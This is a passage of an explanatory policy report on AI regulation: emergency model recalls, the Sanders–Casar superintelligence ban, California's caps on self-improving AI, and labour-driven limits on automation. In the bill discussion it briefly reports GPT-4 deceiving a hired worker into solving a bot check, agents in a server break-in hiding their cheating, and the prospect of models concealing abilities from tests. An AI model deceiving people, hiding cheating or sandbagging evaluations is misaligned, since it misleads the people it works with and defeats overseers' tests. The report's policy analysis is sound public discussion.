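Anthropic, the company that lost most from the June order, said in its statement that evening that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to stop a model if outside testing found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

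The argument for such a power is that releasing a model puts people at risk without their consent, while the company that decides to release it earns the profits. Transformer made this point in the same article in which it condemned the directive as arbitrary. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, wants Congress to make the June review mandatory, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*.

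Frazier and Rozenshtein gave a more practical reason. They argued that even without rules, officials will intervene in an emergency, and will do so in a panic. They published this on 26 May, 17 days before Lutnick's letter, and it turned out to be a good forecast.

Opponents fear that officials would abuse the power. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letters set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving only its own party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a model to help a rival firm in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but a secret framework would make it hard to find out.

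R Street goes further and calls the Fable directive a bad idea applied badly, so a fairer procedure would not answer its objection. One reason to agree is that blocking a model also takes it away from people who protect computer systems, and Anthropic said they use the disputed abilities every day. The partial release of 26 June was meant to address this by restoring Mythos 5 to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure before the public could use Fable. But someone has to choose who gets access first in a staged release, and opponents do not trust officials to hand out that kind of favour.

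Any law would also need a threshold for withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough, no developer could release anything, because nobody yet knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. A workable rule would have to be based on how much harm a jailbreak makes possible beyond what people can already do with other models. Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreak severity. This could help, although these companies would be designing the test for their own products.

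The Center for American Progress proposes a compromise. The president could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the action, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overrule it. These safeguards would work well against a long ban but less well against one like the June order, which ended after 18 days, before most courts would have reached a decision.

A recall power would also cover only some models. Anthropic could take Fable offline within hours because the model ran on the company's own servers. A government cannot recall a model whose weights are already public, so to stop a dangerous one it would have to review models before release. R Street and like-minded critics oppose that kind of preclearance, so a better procedure cannot bring the two sides together on this point.

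## Proposals to ban superintelligence or cap self-improving AI

The June order took finished models away from their users. People who fear an AI takeover want governments to act before or during a model's training, because a system that nobody can control could do harm from inside the laboratory. By early December 2026, members of Congress and of California's legislature had introduced bills to do this, but none had become law.

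The idea reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory paused its training, unlike the biologists who had halted some of their experiments before the Asilomar conference. Within months, Musk announced a new AI laboratory, xAI.

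In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that size and cost are poor guides to danger, since a small specialised model could do more harm than a large one used for routine tasks.

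### What existing laws require

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026 the largest developers in California have had to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state's lawmakers, described the requirements as largely public reporting. The bill text from the California Legislature also requires developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the law gives no official the power to halt a developer's work if an assessment is alarming.

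New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks, and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time adds annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product goes on the market. A company that sells a very capable model in Europe has to assess and reduce the model's risks, but the Act does not forbid the company from building a better one.

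These laws make research more visible without limiting it. How much officials learn will depend on how they implement the laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expected California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's federal bill goes much further. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause less capable systems. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

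The pause would cover any system that takes 10²⁵ or more operations to train. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

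Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar called the "corporate death penalty". They compared these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The pause has no end date and would last until the new department is fully staffed. The 2025 suspension of virus research was also meant to last until a condition was met, in that case a new policy, and it ran more than a year over because officials were slow to write it. Staffing a department that does not exist yet would probably take longer. Few federal departments are ever fully staffed, so a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it after a few weeks by declaring the staffing complete.

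According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. Some of the companies' employees agreed. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quoted an OpenAI safety researcher who supported the bill and a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure AI, which had wanted the June review made mandatory, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach and did not endorse the ban.

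### Would the ban cover models already in use?

The sponsors narrowed the first definition while drafting. Their summary of 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill introduced three weeks later requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains.

The bill still doesn't specify which humans a model should be compared with. Suppose officials list 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 80 of them, a typical professional at 55 and the best specialist at 15. The model is illegal if compared with average adults or typical professionals, but legal if compared with the best specialists. The choice of tasks matters just as much. Leading models translate, write code and answer legal questions better than the average adult, so a list of short written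 tasks would probably make them illegal already, but they would do worse on a list full of jobs like running a hospital ward for a year.

No known model comes near meeting the second definition. Breaking into a company's servers takes far less ability than disempowering humanity. But nobody can safely test whether a model could disempower humanity, so officials would have to judge from lesser abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, and a model that hid its abilities might pass their tests.

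The bill is most likely to cover current models through its "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar told reporters that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. AI models have been able to deceive people for years. In 2023 OpenAI reported that, during a test, GPT-4 claimed to be visually impaired so that a worker it had hired online would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hide their cheating. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

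Roll Call reported that the bill bans systems with these traits. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, described one of them, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign. If the new department only has to monitor these precursors, companies can keep selling their current products, but if the bill bans them, most leading models are illegal. Casar, however, said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology.

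Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) assumed the stricter reading, and objected that the bill would criminalize present systems because of what later ones might do. Sanders and Casar could answer that a law that applies only once superintelligence is unmistakable will come too late. This is a fair reason to regulate models before they reach that point, but a law that can send an engineer to prison for 20 years has to be clear about what it forbids. Congress could fix much of the problem by specifying thresholds, such as help with a weapon beyond what a textbook provides.

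The threshold for the pause is much easier to apply. Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model by multiplying six by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the limit. The pause would therefore apply to work on almost any frontier model of the past two years.

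An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, set its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to a summary on Congress Docket, the bill's definition of superintelligence also includes long-term autonomous operation, a criterion that current models fit less well. Any fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to risk over time. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, warned California that a threshold can end up covering large systems that have proved harmless while missing small ones that better methods have made dangerous.

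### California's recommendations

Newsom had objected in 2024 to a threshold in the bill he vetoed, but the events of summer 2026 changed his mind about much of the rest. In September he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) described the results, released on 18 November, as sweeping recommendations for preventing catastrophe.

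*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises proposals for the state to set baseline safety standards that every AI company would have to meet. Companies would have to prepare ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as after release. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defined as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

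An emergency power set out in state law would address one complaint about the Fable order, that officials had stretched a rule meant for something else. As with any recall, though, a company could shut down only the copies it controls. Testing during training is the larger change. OpenAI had not released some of the models that broke into Hugging Face, so testing them just before release would have been too late.

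A cap on self-improvement is harder to write. If it applied only when no human took part, a company could escape it by having one engineer approve each step. Supporters also disagreed about how strict the proposal was. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised it as a ban on recursive self-improvement, while the governor's office described it as a power to cap self-improvement. A cautious official might never use that power. Either a ban or a cap would need to limit something the state can measure.

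### How a computing cap would work

Computing power is the obvious thing to limit in a cap on self-improving AI. The number of AI researchers a company can use depends on how many chips it can spare to run them, rather than on whom it can hire. A limit on computing power for research therefore restricts both the experiments and the number of automated researchers that run them.

On 7 December California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap computing power for self-improving AI. The largest developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the bill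 targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

The most detailed analysis is *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project. This forecasting group wants AI development to slow down and has advised one of the bill's sponsors. The cap would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From 1 April 2027, they could use at most a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research. Becker has left the percentage blank for now.

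Suppose a developer has a million chips and uses 600,000 for research, 300,000 to serve customers and 100,000 for safety work. A cap of 40 per cent would leave 400,000 for research, a cut of one-third. If progress were proportional to computing power, research that now takes a year would take 18 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. If progress rose with the square root of computing power, the same research would take just under 15 months.

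Research could still grow despite the cap. If the developer doubled its chips every year, the 40 per cent allowed for research would exceed the original 600,000 chips after seven months. Under the cap, research would have the computing power it would otherwise have had seven months earlier. To hold research at 400,000 chips, officials would have to lower the cap to 20 per cent after one year and 10 per cent after two. The developer could also rent out the chips it had taken from research and spend the income on more chips.

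SB 27 therefore adds a waiting period. For a fixed time after a developer last changes a frontier model's weights, it could not use the model to speed up its own research, though it could sell the model, test it and use it for safety work. If AI systems became able to design a successor in two months, a company without this restriction could go through six generations in a year, each built by the one before. A six-month waiting period would limit it to at most two. Lifland and colleagues think the cap would have a strong effect immediately, while the waiting period would matter more once AI did most of the research.

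They also found several ways around the bill. Both controls exempt models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer, so a company could do its research with small models. The exemption would cover more capable models every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations would therefore fall within the exemption in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. A developer could also let a start-up do research with its newest model and then buy the results.

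Enforcement would also start late. The bill does not require independent checks of the monthly reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and developers could choose how to count their operations. For these reasons, Lifland and colleagues think it is quite optimistic to estimate that the bill could achieve a delay of about a year. They forecast that AI systems will outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, so they fear that even starting the cap in April 2027 could be too late.

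### Prospects

Fortune gave the Sanders–Casar bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump, whose White House accord with six companies is voluntary, told the United Nations that September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill and S. 2938 will both lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Sanders–Casar bill may have more influence on elections, since several Democrats who might run for president in 2028 had hurried to publish AI plans.

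California is more likely to act. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, telling supporters that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Besides SB 27, lawmakers have a less drastic bill, AB 1, co-written by the speaker of the state Assembly. It would put independent evaluators inside the leading developers, give the state emergency shutdown powers and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports both bills and expects AB 1 to pass in roughly its present form. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *RTFB* that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, because he would have worried about officials applying it badly.

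AB 1 has better prospects because it mostly adds oversight, while SB 27 would slow the companies down in a race. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so SB 27's April start would also require a two-thirds vote in both houses. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. All three could end up in court, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

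### Rivals, incumbents and surveillance

Trump's main argument against limits is that developers in China would carry on. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said that September, adding that the United States was ahead by a lot. If the American lead were nine months, a six-month pause would shrink it to three, and a one-year pause would put China ahead.

This argument assumes that the winner will be able to control a superintelligence. If nobody can, the country that builds it first gains nothing and harms everyone else. If control is possible, the first country could gain a lasting military advantage, and pausing would be a serious risk. A government that isn't sure which is true has reason to want a pause that binds both sides. The Sanders–Casar bill tells officials to seek international agreements, but its own pause would begin immediately. Casar said some people, including some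 in the tech industry, objected to this. Delaying the pause until China accepted inspections would avoid that risk, but the pause might then never begin.

Another common objection is that strict rules protect established companies. Mowshowitz answers that California's two bills place meaningful restrictions only on the frontier laboratories, which puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. He is mostly right about SB 27, because a start-up that spends less than $1 billion on frontier research is exempt from the cap. A percentage cap still favours larger companies, since 40 per cent of a million chips supports far more research than 40 per cent of 50,000. The objection is stronger against the federal bill. A new company that wanted to train a large model would have to wait for a department to open, apply for a charter and submit its plans, while established firms could keep selling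 older models unless the precursor rules forbade it.

The most far-reaching objection is that enforcement could require mass surveillance. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, the investor Peter Thiel warned that fear of AI could lead people to accept a world government that controlled every computer and logged every keystroke. He thought such a government would be more dangerous than the technology. Thiel has large investments in AI and related companies, but his point does not depend on them, because a rule against training dangerous models has little effect unless someone can detect the training.

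Inspectors could enforce a ban today by watching large data centres and chip factories, without anything like logging keystrokes on laptops. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But enforcement would get harder as methods improved. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips now and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, it will need about 400 chips in five years, and inspectors would have to visit many ordinary businesses and universities. Governments could delay this by restricting research into better methods. They would then be policing ideas, which the American government tried and failed to do with cryptography, and would face the same free-speech challenges. Thiel's warning is therefore exaggerated for the first few years of a ban, but more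 plausible for a permanent one.

People would also lose benefits. Most of the proposals would let them keep using existing systems but would delay or prevent improvements, such as a drug that a better model would have helped to find. The cap in SB 27 might even make current models cheaper, because developers would have more chips available to serve customers. A permanent ban on superintelligence would not have this offsetting benefit, and its supporters have to argue that the gains are not worth the risk or that narrower systems could deliver most of them.

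### Whether governments could still act later

A government that finds these objections persuasive might decide to wait for clearer evidence of danger. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI takeover, thinks the government may have lost the ability to act by then. His paper examines how states could lose the ability to carry out one scheme, in which they would forbid training above a set amount of computing power, move AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance.

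Smuggling or ordinary sales could spread chips to so many places that nobody could find them all. Developers could learn to train large models on many small, scattered groups of chips. Voters might come to depend on AI so heavily that they would reject any limit on it, and AI companies will probably have more money for lobbying. A war between the United States and China would rule out inspections.

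Barnett considers some of these problems reversible, but not the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, and running it only a few. The weights of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival country that no copy survived. From then on, governments would have to monitor every group of chips large enough to run it. This is the best argument for restricting training instead of waiting to block a release.

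He recommends that governments track chips (possibly with devices that report each chip's location), keep chip manufacturing concentrated, require developers to report what their models can do, and start talks with China. He expects these steps to cost relatively little and stresses that they would not halt anything. That is reasonable for measures with other uses, such as chip tracking, which also helps to enforce export controls.

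The case for going further is weaker. Barnett accepts that nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would have applied in any earlier year, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on preserving the option to stop research, or when to use it. Opponents could add that a monitoring system would make it easier for officials to stop research for bad reasons, because they would already have the means.

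### Job losses as the force behind a ban

A lasting ban would need public support for many years. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have suggested that campaigners could win it by using AI accidents. Two other philosophers, Sterri and Skjelbred, doubt this in *Automation and Its Discontents*, because accidents are unpredictable, companies can describe them as glitches that engineers will fix, and a truly dangerous system might behave well until it was too late. The reaction to the break-ins in the summer of 2026 supports their second point, since sceptics blamed poor containment.

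They propose to use unemployment to build support for a ban instead. Mass job losses are harder to dismiss as a glitch, and trade unions have members and experience that AI safety groups lack. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries at once, labour movements could demand an international ban on frontier research to save jobs. The ban would also protect people from an AI takeover, even if the workers did not believe one could happen.

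The plan works only if automation comes as a shock. When jobs disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments placate others with small concessions, and people who lose out tend to blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and therefore suggest that campaigners might, for a time, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

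They discuss several objections to their own plan. Mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise the risk of war and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They reply that slowing automation in advance probably isn't feasible, and that a ban on using AI would let research continue, so lifting the ban would release far more powerful systems all at once. Dangerous models might also arrive before the job losses. They think this unlikely, because investors will want to see products that make money before they fund the next model. The plan might also need some campaigners to speed up automation while others organised the people it put out of work, and they leave open whether anyone could keep that secret.

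History gives the plan limited support. The riots of 1830 are good evidence that people who lose work to machines will fight back, but Parliament responded with soldiers and death sentences and did not ban threshing machines. Leiden's council did prohibit the ribbon loom after weavers rioted, but governments that expect military and commercial power from AI have more in common with Parliament. The timing also looks wrong, because American employers have so far mostly hired fewer people instead of laying off large numbers. Sterri and Skjelbred expect this kind of gradual change to prevent a mass movement.

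Workers also want something different from the campaigners who would organise them. A union could accept pay guarantees and limits on layoffs, and a government could grant both without slowing frontier research. This is presumably why the plan requires campaigners to oppose such help, but that undermines the plan's moral defence. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that automation is usually a permissible way to harm workers because almost everyone benefits in the long run. Under their plan, workers would lose their jobs without compensation, and the ban would then prevent many of the long-run benefits that were supposed to justify the harm.

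## Restrictions sought by workers and voters: layoffs, driverless vehicles and data centres

Workers and voters have won limited restrictions on AI, though no mass movement of jobless workers is demanding an end to AI research. At the end of September 2026, Governor Newsom signed several bills to protect Californian workers from AI, including some that limit its use in patient care and in firing people. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reported that unions had wanted more. Drivers' unions have helped keep driverless taxis off the roads of two other states, and Chinese workers have won cases against employers who replaced them with AI. Dozens of American towns have voted against data centres.

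### What politicians propose

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, measured how often politicians talk about restricting AI to protect workers. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model identified 5,317 of them as linking AI to work. In a check on 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed on relevance 97.8 per cent of the time.

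The model then sorted the politicians' proposals into four categories.

| Response | What it includes | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Bans, moratoriums, robot taxes, safeguards, a say for workers | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, education, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
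| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

Restriction appears to be about as popular as training and far more popular than compensation, but the category is very broad. In Chueri and Törnberg's breakdown, 36 per cent of it concerned copyright and the protection of creative and media work, and 24 per cent concerned rules designed not to hinder innovation. Safeguards against job losses made up 27 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all the proposals. Retraining employees made up about 9 per cent. Many safeguards do not slow AI, so proposals to slow it to protect jobs were probably rarer still. The breakdown is exploratory, and the shares could be somewhat off.

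Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI threatens workers at all. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described it as a threat. Radical-right parties, much like conservatives and liberals, mostly described it as an opportunity, although earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support the radical right. Governing parties were more positive about AI than opposition parties with similar ideologies. A party that calls for limits in opposition may therefore lose interest in them once it is responsible for economic growth, though the study did not track individual parties as they entered government.

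Speeches are an imperfect guide to policy. AI and work took up less than one per cent of parliamentary debate even in 2026, and the data end before that summer's break-ins. Chueri and Törnberg cite surveys in which citizens support slowing technological change, so the public may be more uneasy than the speeches suggest. Much of the pressure has come through unions, courts and local ballots.

### Layoffs in China

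China was not in the study. Its workers cannot vote the government out or form independent unions, but its leaders still have reason to worry about what unemployed people might do. On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines on AI and employment. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks, including monitoring risks to jobs and strengthening social security for people in flexible work.

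China's guidelines come closest to restricting automation in their advice to companies on its pace. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), they say that AI should go first to industries that are dangerous or short of workers, and that companies in labour-intensive industries should carefully manage the scope, pace and intensity of its use. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that the guidelines also call for job-risk assessments of high-impact AI projects. They urge but do not require employers to give affected workers advance notice and help them find new jobs.

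Individual workers have won firmer protection through labour disputes. Chinese law lets an employer dismiss someone when a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and they cannot agree on new terms. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work and dismissed him. The company said AI was such a change. The arbitrators disagreed, because the company had chosen to adopt AI and could have foreseen the effect on its staff.

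A court in Hangzhou publicised a similar decision in April 2026. AI had taken over part of a quality checker's work, and his employer offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. He refused, and the employer dismissed him. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful and did not accept that an offer with such a large pay cut was reasonable.

These decisions make it more expensive to replace workers but do not prevent it. Severance for a lawful dismissal is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and a worker whose dismissal was unlawful can claim twice as much. Someone who earned 20,000 yuan a month for ten years would receive 400,000 yuan instead of 200,000. If the company saves that worker's whole wage by using software, it recovers the extra payment in ten months. A company can also wait for contracts to expire, or stop hiring.

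Chinese companies have reason to cut jobs gradually, because an employer that wants to dismiss 20 or more people at once, or a tenth of its staff, must first consult the union or the workers and report its plan to the authorities. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) described firms that were cutting jobs quietly as AI tools replaced roles, and avoiding mass layoffs to maintain stability. This may be enough for the government if it mainly wants to prevent unrest, but it does little for the people who lose their jobs one at a time.

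The government is also promoting AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The October guidelines also call for more AI training and new AI occupations. A company that follows both policies has to adopt AI quickly but cut jobs slowly, which is easiest if its sales are growing. Neither policy calls for Chinese laboratories to slow their research.

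### India's refusal of driverless cars

India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, has refused to allow driverless cars. In Press Trust of India's *Driverless cars will not be allowed in India* (2017), he said that they would lead to joblessness and that the government would train drivers instead. In December 2023, he said he would "never allow" them, according to Business Today's *Driverless cars will never come to India*. Business Standard's *Will driverless cars run on Indian roads* quoted his estimate that seven to eight million people would lose their jobs.

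More people than that drive for a living. The *Science & Technology Policy Brief* from PRS India, a legislative research group, cites a government survey from 2022–23. In that survey, about 15 million people, or 3 per cent of the workforce, drove two-, three- and four-wheeled vehicles commercially, and truck and bus drivers made up another 1 per cent. But many of the 15 million drive motorcycles and auto-rickshaws, which a driverless car would not directly replace, so Gadkari's figure could be reasonable for the jobs at risk.

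The minister's statements are not law. The Week's *Experts stress on govt framing comprehensive framework for operation of autonomous vehicles* (2025) quoted an expert who said that India had no specific law or operating procedures for autonomous vehicles. The main motor vehicle law does not cover the problems they raise, such as who is liable in a crash. Companies therefore have no clear route to approval, and the minister can keep driverless cars out by leaving the law unchanged. The same expert described a plan to introduce highly automated vehicles on some routes and in some cities by 2040, so the minister's "never" may not be official policy.

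The refusal has lasted for years without much opposition, perhaps because it costs companies little. Suppose the sensors and computers in a driverless taxi add $10,000 a year to its running costs. If a driver earns $3,000 a year, the company saves money by keeping him, even if it needs two drivers to keep the car in use. If a driver costs $50,000, as one might in New York, the company has a strong reason to fight the ban. *Transport Minister Nitin Gadkari Says He Won't Allow Driverless Cars In India* (Jha, 2025) reports that Gadkari has also pointed to India's mixed traffic of bullock carts, bicycles and trucks. India might not have robotaxis yet even if he had allowed them.

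The harm from the refusal could grow as the technology gets cheaper and safer. India recorded more than 177,000 road deaths in 2024 (Vengattil and Shah, 2026, *India clears way for self-driving, safety car tech to reduce road deaths*). But the government does not object to automation that keeps the driver. In June 2026 it stopped requiring a licence for the radar sensors used in emergency braking, which are also a basis for self-driving. The same month it drafted cybersecurity and software rules for connected and autonomous vehicles, due to take effect in phases from October (Abidi, 2026, *India Drafts Mandatory Cybersecurity, Software-Update Rules for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*). These policies let Indian engineers develop much of the technology while drivers keep their jobs. Gadkari was still promoting driving work in November 2026, when he urged states to adopt rules for ride-hailing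 companies because they would create employment (IANS, 2026, *Gadkari urges states to adopt motor vehicle aggregator guidelines*).

### Robotaxis in New York and Massachusetts

In the United States, drivers' unions have had to fight companies that are eager to enter the market. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities by June 2026. It offered no paid rides in New York City, the country's most lucrative ride-hailing market, where the mayor, the taxi industry and the unions all opposed it.

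In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial robotaxi pilots outside New York City. Cities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in, and companies would have paid a $1 million fee. She dropped the plan in February, before legislators formally considered it. Jefferson (2026) reported in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that, as of September, no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state. Waymo's permit to test cars in New York City with a person at the wheel had expired. Existing rules already kept robotaxis out, but two legislators had introduced a bill to ban them outright.

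Safety campaigners and the Independent Drivers Guild, which receives money from Uber, helped the unions. Uber has used driverless cars from other companies, but Waymo competes with it for passengers. Sellers (2026) argued in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* that Uber's support for drivers was really about Waymo. Uber's interest makes it harder to tell how much the drivers could have achieved alone, but it does not make their fear less genuine.

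Waymo also put up little resistance. It spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that a group backed by Uber spent $12.7 million over the same period on a campaign for cheaper car insurance, more than any other special interest in the state spent. That campaign succeeded. Waymo has since started funding an advocacy group whose advisers include a former head of the state's motor vehicle department, so the drivers may face stronger opposition next time.

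Some New Yorkers may have been injured because of the delay. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles, but they retracted the study after the company pointed out serious errors. Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, says the revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 87 per cent fewer with serious injury or death.

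That comparison probably overstates the safety of robotaxis somewhat, because Waymo has not carried paying passengers in New York and its record comes from other cities. Federal officials are also investigating a crash in which one of its cars struck a child near a school in California. Even so, Sam Schwartz, who led the study, is a prominent sceptic of self-driving cars and had good reason to resist this result. New York should take the safety benefits seriously, although a pilot in Buffalo would have captured only a small part of them.

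Drivers won a similar victory more quietly in Massachusetts, where the governor's office dropped a provision to legalise driverless ride services from an economic development bill, according to a *Boston Globe* report relayed by Wilkins (2026) in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. Officials had met labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers. The unions kept campaigning and rallied against Waymo in Cambridge in October, according to Petersen (2026) in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*.

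*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill in Washington, DC, that would allow driverless cars but, in exchange, let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively and cap each operator at 200 cars. If each car gave 20 rides a day, an operator could sell at most 4,000 rides a day. The cap would slow drivers' loss of work while still letting the city learn how safe the cars are on its streets. But bargaining rights will help drivers less if the council later raises the cap and few drivers are left.

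### Data centres on the ballot

AI's opponents had their broadest success in local votes on data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) attributes this count to CNBC and cites Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in favour of data centres.

The measures in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) varied in force. They included bans, limits on electrical capacity and referendums on the zoning of particular sites, but also advisory questions that only asked for residents' opinions. The number of victories is therefore a better measure of public feeling than of how much construction the votes stopped.

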